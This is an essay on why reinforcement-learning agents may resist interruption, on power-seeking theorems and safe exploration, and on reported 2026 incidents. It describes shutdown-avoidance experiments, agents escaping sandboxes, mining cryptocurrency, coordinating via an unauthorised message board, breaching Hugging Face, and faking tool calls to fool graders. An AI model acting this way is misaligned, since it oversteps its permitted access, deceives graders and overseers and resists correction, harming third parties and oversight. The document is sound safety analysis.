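Both versions of Sarsa are on-policy, but they behave differently. Evolution strategies vary the policy and keep the changes that raise the total reward. They work without assumptions about how actions lead to rewards, so any effect an override has on the total influences which changes are kept.

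A further experiment separates the two responses. The agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, and in both places exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 point more than doing the task properly. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points. The Q-learning agent chose reality, tried to exploit the flaw everywhere and was caught. The usual version of Sarsa chose the simulation, where the supervisor did not check its policy. Evolution strategies produced a policy that did the task properly in the simulation but exploited the flaw in reality. Each algorithm gave the same result in all 100 training runs.

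Langlois and Everitt consider the Q-learning agent arguably the most desirable, despite its low score, because its failure makes the flawed reward obvious to the supervisor. However, an algorithm that ignores overrides of its actions also ignores damage to itself. In another puzzle, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its moves are random. The algorithms that left the off-switch alone drank the whisky, while those that disabled the switch avoided it.

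### What carries over to language models

The Q-learning guarantee doesn't apply to the usual training of language-model agents. Group-relative training is a *policy-gradient* method, which changes the policy directly in the direction that raises the return. Leike and colleagues list policy gradients among the methods that aren't safely interruptible, and Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods in general can be made safely interruptible.

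Langlois and Everitt didn't test language models or policy gradients. Evolution strategies is the closest match in the table to a group-relative update, because both use the total score of each rollout. If an interrupted rollout scores 0, the update formula doesn't estimate what it would have earned had it continued, so the incentive is the same as in the 20-step example.

Orseau and Armstrong warn that discarding interrupted rollouts, an obvious fix, is likely to introduce its own bias. Suppose a reckless method passes 4 times in 10 and operators halt the other 6 attempts, while a careful method passes 6 times in 10 and never has to be halted. Once the halted rollouts are discarded, the reckless method has a perfect record, so training reinforces it over the careful one. Riedl and Harrison instead propose continuing the interrupted episode in a simulation so that the agent keeps collecting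 reward. For a coding agent, that would require a convincing copy of the server.

Evidence from real training runs is thin and mixed. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues in which models with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown when answering questionnaires. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) measured how often the open model OLMo-3 showed behaviour such as self-preservation, acquiring resources or resisting oversight over the course of its reinforcement learning. The rate was 25.0 per cent before this training, 46.1 per cent near step 200 and 11.8 per cent at the end. The judges who scored the behaviour agreed only moderately, so the levels are uncertain. The result counts against the idea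 that reinforcement learning always makes models more resistant to oversight, but it doesn't test the incentive described here, which arises only when interruptions during training reduce reward.

Trained models sometimes keep working after a request to stop. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted such requests into recorded work sessions and let seven models check that the request came from their operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on software fixes, 3.6 per cent on command-line tasks and 1.4 per cent on recorded developer conversations. The highest rate for one model was 11.7 per cent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks. In 22 per cent of the non-compliant responses on those tasks, the model put the task first, which is consistent with a learned preference for finishing. But in 39 per cent the model called the request suspicious,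 and Biyani and colleagues caution that stated reasons don't establish a model's motivation. When the researchers removed the checking procedure, Claude Fable 5's rate of non-compliance on these tasks rose from 0 to 23 per cent, so uncertainty about who is asking may explain some apparent resistance.

Unclear instructions can have a similar effect. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), reviews an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who told thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems and then warned them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided the shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the models were told to allow it, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models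 stopped resisting when told exactly how to let the shutdown happen. A strong preference against being stopped should have persisted after that clarification, so much of the original behaviour looks like a misunderstanding about which instruction took priority.

### The power-seeking theorems

The examples so far each use a particular reward. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked what the best policy looks like under *most* rewards. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to get what it might want from there:

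$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest return available from state $s$ under reward function $R$, and the average is over many possible reward functions. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for already being in $s$, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. If the agent can instead either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, its current state has a power of 2/3, because the agent can choose whichever of the two states has the higher reward.

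A counting argument shows why the best policy often avoids shutdown. Suppose an agent can end up permanently in any of four places, one of which is "switched off", and each has a different reward. There are 24 ways to assign the four rewards to the four places. "Switched off" gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and the best policy avoids shutdown in the other 18. With 99 alternatives to shutdown instead of three, the best policy avoids it in 99 per cent of assignments. Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this result for environments with suitable symmetries. They conclude that policies that maximize average reward tend to avoid shutdown.

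The theorems concern optimal policies in finite environments, but Turner and colleagues note that learned policies are rarely optimal and that in many real tasks the agent can't observe the full state. They also show that seeking power can be suboptimal for most reward functions, as in one small environment where the move that leads to more power is optimal for only a third of them. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists further results for decision-makers whose objectives designers can swap and for goals compatible with an agent's training. It also reports that Turner has since argued that trained policies don't optimize reward, and it leaves open whether current frontier models represent shutdown as undesirable.

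Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to predicting an agent's behaviour by counting the possible reward functions that would favour it. Developers don't assign rewards at random. A person who helps an old woman across the street could have had many values that favoured robbing her, but that doesn't make robbery likely. The count also depends on how one models the environment. If designers replaced the single "switched off" state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep for ever, the same theorem would imply that most agents prefer counting sheep. Thorstad adds that avoiding shutdown is very different from taking resources from everyone else, which Turner and colleagues offer only as a conjecture.

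These objections make the theorems less reliable for predicting how an arbitrary AI system will behave. They weaken the 20-step example much less, because it doesn't rely on counting possible rewards. The agent in that example is rewarded for finishing, and an interruption prevents it from finishing. For a trained agent, it is therefore more informative to ask how much reward it lost to interruptions during training than how many imaginable rewards would favour survival.

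### Why the theorems don't explain wrecked infrastructure

Turner and colleagues' results also imply that optimal agents tend to preserve useful things. In their example of a robot crossing a room with a vase in it, most reward functions favour not breaking the vase straight away, because breaking it removes options. By the same reasoning, an agent that will need the package cache for its next 20 tasks should keep it. The theorems help explain why an agent would disable an off-switch, but not why it would wreck the infrastructure it runs on. An agent that does so must have a short horizon, be scored on too narrow a scope, or not know what its action will destroy.

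Counting consequences over a longer period helps to protect the cache, but it can therefore also give the agent more reason to disable interruptions. Suppose the agent faces ten of the 20-step tasks in a row, its return is the undiscounted total reward from all ten, and disabling an interruption is permanent. The expected return is about 3.6 if the agent leaves the interruption alone and about 9.9 if it disables it at the first opportunity. The gain from disabling has grown from 0.59 to more than 6. This is one reason some researchers prefer to train agents over short horizons and use a person's approval in place of the later consequences.

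## Why trial and error alone cannot guarantee safety

Suppose the designers have repaired the reward so that it counts all harm, to everyone, for as long as the harm lasts, and interruptions don't lower it. The coding agent still has to find out which commands are harmful. If it can find out only by running them, it will learn about some permanent losses by causing them.

### Two doors

An agent with no prior knowledge faces two identical doors. One leads to a room where it receives a reward of 1 per step forever, and the other to a permanent trap where it receives 0. If the agent opens the left door with probability $p$ and the right door otherwise, it is trapped with probability $p$ if the trap is on the left and $1-p$ if it is on the right. These probabilities add up to 1, so in at least one of the two cases the agent is trapped at least half the time. No algorithm can do better, because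 the agent has nothing to learn from before it chooses and can't escape the trap afterwards. If standing still also gives a reward of 0, never opening a door is no better than being trapped.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a similar pair of environments to show that no algorithm can guarantee low *regret*, the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return.

Most guarantees in reinforcement learning avoid the problem by assuming that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, so there are no traps. Other proofs assume that the agent is reset after every episode, or compare it only with the best policy available from its current state. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that an agent in a trap succeeds by that last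 measure, because every action there is equally good.

Kosoy observes that algorithms designed under these assumptions for low regret in this sense, over a wide enough class of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they include a phase of random exploration. Resets don't make the shared server free of traps, because they don't restore the cache.

### An agent that tries everything

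A more modest goal would be an agent that eventually does well, whatever happens on the way. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that pursuing even this goal leads to disaster in a dangerous environment.

They measure a policy's value $V$ on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the maximum reward at every future step. An agent with policy $\pi$ is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment $\nu$ that a computer program could simulate,

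$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

with probability 1. Here $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$, and $V^*_\nu$ is the best value available from that point on. The standard forgives any past mistake, so an agent in a trap can meet it.

The theorem also assumes that the agent's value never approaches 1 in the real environment, which the paper calls the No Heaven assumption. Then any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means that after some time the agent never again has a recognizable opportunity to cause the event with even a small fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent eventually either destroys itself or loses the ability to. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, since an advanced agent that can't even destroy itself has lost much of its normal ability to act.

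The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the agent keeps getting the chance to carry out some plan, such as overwriting the server's boot files, but gives up on it for good after nine attempts.
2. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the tenth attempt, and after that pays the maximum reward for ever. It is a strange environment, but a program could simulate it, so the agent has to do well there too.
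3. The agent never makes the tenth attempt. It therefore has the same experiences in both environments and behaves the same way in both.
4. In the second environment, a tenth attempt would be worth 1. By the No Heaven assumption the agent is getting less than that, and the gap never closes. So the agent isn't asymptotically optimal after all.
5. The same argument works for any plan and any number of attempts, so the agent must try every plan infinitely often. If a plan destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$ each time, the chance of surviving $n$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which shrinks to zero. With $\varepsilon$ at 1 per cent, it is below 0.7 per cent after 500 attempts.

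A slightly weaker version of the result covers agents that are optimal only on average over time. In the paper, one author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, so he could never rule out that he was missing something wonderful, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out.

Real agents don't have to be asymptotically optimal, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. Their example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes expected reward under a prior over all computable environments and may stop exploring. In their simplified version, one action always gives a reward of 1/2, while another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or else gives 0 forever. If the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that the action will ever give a reward falls to about 1 per cent.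 Trying again is then worth at most 0.46, against 0.5 for the first action, so the agent stops. If the second action would have started giving rewards at step 150, the agent never finds out. Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable, given the alternative.

Language-model agents aren't asymptotically optimal either, because their training ends after a finite number of rollouts and group-relative training doesn't make them try every plan infinitely often. The theorem therefore doesn't predict that the coding agent will wreck its server. But it does mean that nobody can guarantee that an agent will both learn by its own trial and error to do as well as possible in any environment and survive a dangerous one.

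### Exploring only where there is a way back

Eight years earlier, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, had proposed letting an agent explore only if it could probably get home again. Suppose someone recalls the agent at a random time $T$, when it is in state $S_T$. Its exploration policy is *$\delta$-safe* if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ such that

$$\Pr\big(\text{the agent gets from } S_T \text{ back to } s_0 \text{ by following } \pi_r\big) \ge \delta$$

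where $s_0$ is the home state. The probability covers both chance and the agent's uncertainty about how its environment works. Among the policies that pass, the agent picks the one that explores best.

The return policy has to work despite that uncertainty. If the agent is sure that a way back exists but doesn't know whether it lies up or to the left, the trip may still be unsafe. Safety is also a property of whole policies, not single actions, since a step that is harmless once may be fatal if the agent repeats it. This makes the exact condition very hard to compute (it is NP-hard), so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. The stricter condition can overestimate the risk, and in one small example it doubled the estimated chance of getting stuck.

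They tested the method on a simulated rover exploring a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could enter craters it couldn't leave. An ordinary explorer soon got stuck in one and scored 3,214 on the paper's measure of how much the rover learned about the terrain. The safe explorer scored 7,680 at a safety level of $\delta = 0.98$, 12,660 at 0.90 and 35,975 at 0.70. Caution therefore helped exploration as well as safety. Perfect safety wasn't possible on this terrain, but a safety level of 0.70 accepts up to a 30 per cent chance of no return, which is a lot for a rover.

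The rover could do this because it had a height map from orbit and information about which slopes it could climb, and it could measure the ground ahead before driving onto it. Without such knowledge, an agent faces the same problem as with the two doors, where no policy that opens one is safe above the 50 per cent level. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) offers similar guarantees with less computation, but its method also has to start from a set of states already known to be safe. For the coding agent, "home" would be the server with its cache, logs and monitor intact, and the agent would need to know in advance which commands it could undo. A later section describes agents that try to learn this.

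### Why one catastrophe may not be enough

An agent that learns by trial and error can repeat the same kind of catastrophe, as Lipton, Kumar and colleagues (2016) found in *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. They studied deep Q-networks (DQNs), which use a neural network to estimate the Q-values described in the previous section.

An agent that keeps its value estimates in a table has a separate entry for each state, so updates for other states don't overwrite what it learned from a bad experience. A neural network uses the same weights for every state. Once an agent that uses a network has learned to avoid a cliff, states near the cliff make up an ever smaller share of its training data. Updates for other states can then raise its value estimates near the cliff until it walks off again.

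Lipton and colleagues built a simple game to show that trial and error alone cannot guarantee safety. The player moves left or right on a hill and earns more the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far. A deep Q-network (DQN) quickly learned to turn back near the top. As training continued, it alternated between turning back and always climbing, and its rate of falls leveled off above zero. On Cart-Pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, a DQN typically had 4,000 to 5,000 catastrophes.

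Their remedy, *intrinsic fear*, trains a second network $F$ to estimate the probability that a state will lead to catastrophe within a set number of steps. The learning target for the Q-value becomes

$$r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s')$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second network trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, so the dangerous ones don't fade from its data as they do from the DQN's.

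On the hill, every agent with intrinsic fear eventually stopped falling. On Cart-Pole, the successful runs had only a few hundred catastrophes, but this depended on how early the warning came. In failed runs, the second network gave warning only five moves before the pole fell, too late for the agent to recover. Scores rose in all three Atari games, but in Seaquest the agents lost lives about as often as before.

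The method needs a detector that recognizes a catastrophe once it has happened, and the agent has to experience some catastrophes before the second network can learn anything. The agent must also pass through a series of dangerous states before each catastrophe. Lipton and colleagues say the method might fail where a single action can cause a catastrophe from any state. An agent that can run a delete command is close to that case.

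Researchers no longer train most agents this way, but a similar drift is possible in principle under group-relative training. When no rollout in a group deletes the cache, the update does not specifically discourage deletion. Today's language-model agents do repeat ordinary mistakes. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) tracked agents that had failed a task and then corrected the error. For the base agent, 52.4 per cent of repairs still held at a second encounter with the task, and 42.9 per cent at a third. A method that stores lessons from each repair raised these figures to 76.9 and 67.3 per cent. These failures occurred on benchmark tasks and were not catastrophes, and they may reflect variation between attempts rather than overwritten weights. Still, an agent that has corrected a mistake once can't be relied on to avoid it later.

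### Asking someone who knows

The agent at the two doors needs information from another source, such as a person who knows the building. In Kosoy's *delegative reinforcement learning*, the agent can hand any step to an advisor, who acts in its place while the agent watches. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-run value, and in every state it must have at least some small probability of taking the best action.

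The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the environment works and how the advisor behaves. It picks one at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking that action. If so, it treats the action as safe and takes it. Otherwise it delegates the step to the advisor, learns from what the advisor does and drops hypotheses that have become too unlikely.

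With a discount factor of $\gamma$, the agent looks roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead. Kosoy proves that its average regret per step shrinks in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, while the number of delegations grows only as $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. Looking 10,000 times further ahead therefore takes about ten times as many delegations. The bounds get much worse as the number of hypotheses grows, and the proof covers only environments with finitely many states.

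The agent judges whether an action is safe only by whether the advisor might take it. If the engineer advising the coding agent sometimes empties the shared cache, the agent will learn to treat emptying it as safe.

Cohen and colleagues respond to their theorem with an agent called Mentee, which drops the restriction to finitely many states. It explores only by deferring to a mentor, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. Its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and its probability of deferring falls to zero. In a small grid world full of traps, with a mentor that avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random, Mentee deferred on about 6.7 per cent of steps and outscored both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents. However, only its exploration is safe, because Mentee can still generalize badly and walk into a trap when it acts on its own beliefs.

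Cohen and Hutter (2020) tried to close that gap in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent selects just enough of its most probable world models to cover a share $\beta$ of its belief, say 95 per cent. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those models. It defers to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every option has a worst case of zero. Like Mentee, it eventually performs at least as well as its mentor and asks less and less often.

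For a very broad class of events, this agent will probably never be the first to cause one, even if its designers never described the event. Take an event $E$ that hasn't happened yet, such as the loss of the server's logs. One possible model of the world is identical to the true one until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward for ever. No evidence can count against this model in particular while $E$ has never happened. If $\beta$ is high enough, the model stays among those the agent considers, so causing $E$ always has a worst case of zero. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

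$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the agent's initial belief in the true model and $c_E$ is the initial weight of the doomsday model relative to it. If their product is 0.001, a 99 per cent guarantee requires $\beta$ to be 0.99999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, which would raise the agent's belief in the true model. They give no limit on the total number of queries, and the agent is far too expensive to compute except with very simple models.

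If the engineer acting as mentor deletes the logs by mistake and the reward continues, the evidence contradicts the doomsday model for log deletion, and the theorem no longer covers that event. Cohen and Hutter ask the mentor to act, not just to veto bad ideas, because a person might never carry out some long and dangerous sequence of commands, yet fail to recognize the danger when an agent proposes it.

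Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) later studied how much help an agent needs when it never sees exactly the same situation twice. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* first proves that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where the mentor's choice in one gives no information about the right choice in another. An agent that seldom asks has to guess in most regions, and the small risks from its wrong guesses accumulate.

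A guarantee becomes possible if the mentor follows a rule simple enough to learn. The agent acts alone when the situation resembles one where the mentor chose the same action, and asks the mentor otherwise. Over a long enough run, its total chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's. The proof assumes that an action the mentor took in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. For shell commands, "similar" would have to mean similar in consequences, because a one-character typo can turn a command that deletes a temporary folder into one that deletes everything above it.

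The 2025 paper by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extends this to agents that must also earn reward, with no resets and an unlimited number of states. Over $T$ steps, the bound on queries grows as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constants, a million steps would take about 32,000 queries with one dimension, 534,000 with ten and 934,000 with a hundred. These are upper limits, and a good agent might need far fewer. For anything as complicated as a server, though, the theorem allows the agent to ask at nearly every step for a very long time.

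All these guarantees compare the agent with its mentor. If the mentor has a 5 per cent chance of wrecking the server over the whole run, the theorem guarantees only that the agent's risk won't be much higher. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better not to use the agent in applications where no almost perfectly safe mentor exists.

Mentors can also be too cautious, which seems to do less harm. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested a supervisor who wrongly rejected some of the correct work that GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra produced over sequences of twenty requests. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered the completion rate by at most 2 percentage points. Rejecting half removed most of the benefit of supervision, though the agents still did no worse than with no supervisor. The experiment didn't test a supervisor who approves something destructive, which is the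 error that matters for traps.

### What a pretrained model knows beforehand

A language model can often identify which of two actions would be fatal without trying either, because its training text contains warnings. This is an advantage over the agents in these theorems, but relying on such warnings has two weaknesses.

An agent can't settle local facts from general knowledge alone. Deleting a cache is routine on one server and ruins other people's work on another, and the agent can't learn which server it is on from text written before it arrived. Often it can check with little risk, for example by listing the jobs that use the cache, which changes nothing. When checking doesn't settle the question, *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that agents should be able to abstain. A wrong assumption at an early step carries into every later step, and an irreversible action limits what can be corrected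 afterward.

The second is that reinforcement learning can override what the model knew. A common safeguard is a KL penalty, which lowers the score when the model's probabilities move away from those of the original model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the policy that this kind of training aims for:

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0(x)$ is the original model's probability of producing output $x$, $r(x)$ is the reward, and $\beta$ is now the strength of the penalty. The original model acts as a prior, and reward acts as evidence against it. Suppose the original model wipes the logs in 1 of every 10,000 rollouts, and wiping them raises the reward from 0 to 1. The target policy wipes them in about 2.7 of every 10,000 rollouts with $\beta = 1$, and in about 69 per cent with $\beta = 0.1$. A large enough reward can make any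 output likely unless its original probability is exactly zero.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) argues that the safeguard is even weaker for advanced agents. The original model only predicts what people would write, and because it is uncertain, it must assign some probability to things a trusted person would never do. The paper proves that keeping an advanced agent close to such a predictor doesn't reliably control it. An experiment in fine-tuning a language model gave some evidence that the problem matters in practice, though current systems were too weak to show the full failure. The paper proposes that agents instead avoid anything the trusted person *might* not do, so that uncertainty would make them more cautious.

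Designers could also forbid some acts outright, whatever the reward. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) argues that this would make exploration safer, and that the agent would lose little by never learning about extremely harmful acts because they are very unlikely to be the best ones. This argument applies to wiping a whole disk, but less clearly to deleting a cache. Deleting a cache is sometimes the right thing to do, so any rule against it would have to specify the exceptions.

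## What has happened while language-model agents were trained and tested

The coding agent and its shared server are hypothetical, but AI companies have reported similar problems on their own machines. Knowing whether the model was learning at the time helps to identify the cause in each case. An evaluation leaves the model's weights fixed, so it can bring out an existing habit but can't create one.

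### ROME's remote connection and cryptocurrency mining

Alibaba's team trained ROME largely on programming tasks in which the agent used tools and ran code. Each task had its own sandbox, and a separate program limited which network addresses the sandbox could contact. The team expected that if the agent crashed or damaged its files, the damage would stay inside the sandbox.

*Let It Flow* reports that the agent probed Alibaba's internal network and opened and used a remote connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. The team warns that such a connection can erode supervisors' control. The agent also diverted some of the training GPUs (processors) to mining cryptocurrency. It was not prompted to do any of this, and its tasks didn't require it.

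The first warning came not from the training curves but from Alibaba Cloud's firewall, which early one morning reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. The team suspected a badly configured network or an outside attacker. When the violations recurred over several runs, the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the model's logs showed the agent starting the actions that caused it.

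The mining took computing power away from training, raised costs and exposed the company to legal trouble. The team does not say how large the loss was and mentions no deleted data.

The logs are good evidence that the agent did these things, but much weaker evidence of why. The team calls the acts "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning, but its account doesn't show that they raised reward. Mining seems unlikely to have done so, since unit tests give no credit for cryptocurrency and mining uses up processors. A remote connection might help with some tasks, for example by fetching a missing file, but the team doesn't report that it did.

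The team also found no clear pattern in when the violations occurred. This is slight evidence against the idea that training was steadily strengthening a habit, although irregular timing could hide a slow increase. After the incident, the team wrote safety examples for further training, which a later section covers.

### OpenAI's training runs in May and June 2026

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began reinforcement learning on several research models that it didn't intend to release. In many of the tasks, agents had no internet access and no permitted way to contact one another. They could install software from Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted and many sandboxes shared.

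The trouble started with tasks that the agents had no proper way to finish. On 8 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents that it couldn't open without the internet. It attacked the package service to try to get online and failed, but left a file on the service. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database reasoned that another agent might have it and left a note asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the package service into a message board. By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in the service to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the board.

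According to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison, based on a talk by OpenAI, training of a new "highly persistent" model began on 11 June. The board and the route to the internet were therefore already in use during the training of this model, which later drove the attack on Hugging Face.

An internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. The people who led the response to a security incident in July didn't grasp how significant the messages were. OpenAI worked out most of what had happened in training only afterwards, by searching the recorded reasoning and actions of past rollouts with automated monitors.

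In May, agents in one research workload found publicly exposed credentials belonging to users of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and used them to create a repository there. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July breach.

Unlike the ROME team, OpenAI has examples of harmful or forbidden acts that earned reward, which are evidence about the cause of such behavior. One agent had to recreate a software library by comparing its outputs with those of a hidden original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it into its answer and received a positive reward. Another had to publish a post with a specified time on a practice social-media site, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment, gained full control of the machine and changed the time from there, which also earned reward.

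OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that such probing became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model behind the July attack. Agents sent each other unauthorised messages at a roughly constant rate, but the more serious ones, such as those sharing data, became much more common. OpenAI believes agents first generalised this behaviour from other training tasks, in which they did better by using an authorised tool for working together.

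The rewarded acts became more common, as one would expect of a reinforced habit. But a model that gets better at programming also gets better at finding weaknesses in its environment, so some of the increase might have occurred even without reward for probing. Training a copy on the same tasks with the faulty ones removed would help separate the two causes.

### The package-service outage

OpenAI evaluated models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known vulnerability and must exploit that vulnerability to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the tasks without some of the safeguards in its products.

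On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator access to the package service. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to the evaluation. On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. Heavy agent activity continued, and the package service went down late on 4 July.

OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on 5 July. This time responders found the unauthorised administrator access, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They then rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board. Evaluations resumed on 7 July.

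Of these events, the outage is most like the hypothetical deletion of the shared package cache. The agents overloaded a service that other work depended on, and the score for retrieving a flag didn't account for the disruption. OpenAI attributes the outage to the volume of activity and doesn't suggest that any agent wanted to bring the service down. An agent that needed the service to reach the internet had good reason to keep it running.

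### The breach of Hugging Face

By 8 July, agents in new ExploitGym runs had regained internet access and set up another message board. Between 10 and 13 July, they used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on 41 of the platform's production dataset workers. They also obtained internal credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Other agents attacked OpenAI's research infrastructure, and by 19 July they had administrator control of a computing cluster.

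Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Three days later, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity connected with the package service. OpenAI linked the two incidents on 20 July. It already used monitors to read models' reasoning in many training runs, but it hadn't applied them to these evaluations.

Responders then removed 22 agent-created administrator accounts and began rebuilding the compromised cluster. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model. The company reports no effect on customer data or products.

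*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published by METR, which evaluates AI models, covers part of this. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents had used the main message board, and some 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of the research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

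The investigators confirmed the broad course of the attack. They had too much material to read by hand, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Their remit didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the evidence of rising rates comes only from OpenAI.

### A reward that the agents had imagined

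METR found that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to compute the flags without breaking into the target programs. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the grader would disqualify anyone who hadn't used the intended vulnerability. OpenAI's technical report instead describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online.

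OpenAI's version of the grader had no such check. The agents could have submitted their computed flags and received full marks, so days of hacking did not raise their scores. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 showed interest in the grader, and that this interest was the main motive for about 60. These labels are approximate because METR had little time to check them, but they fit the description of reward-seeking given earlier.

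The same belief led agents to tamper with the record of their own actions. At least 20 per cent of the agents in METR's dataset expressed clear interest in altering their transcripts, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked tool calls. All the fakes METR found were small tests. In their stated reasoning, the agents were always trying to fool the automated grader, never a human. But a transcript that fools a grader could also fool a human investigator, so an agent can damage oversight without any aim involving its overseers.

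The OpenAI and METR investigations don't entirely agree. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors, but METR found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI had supplied.

Agents also wrecked their own runs to help other agents. Some looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and pressed them to break their own target programs, to test whether a rigged copy would replace the broken program. One agent was told to go ahead "if you accept permadeath". Another agreed to try to force a reset of its environment, and its transcript ended right after.

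A reward confined to an agent's own task doesn't easily explain why agents volunteered. Part of the explanation may be that many of them had already seen a computed flag and thought the grader would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose. Others reasoned explicitly about helping their peers, which fits OpenAI's suggestion that cooperation learned in training had spread to situations where nobody wanted it.

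Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent took part. Some agents left the board after recognising the activity as unethical. One agent could have deleted or rebooted Hugging Face's servers and refrained, but it kept using its stolen access.

### Impossible tasks and production settings

None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

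$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

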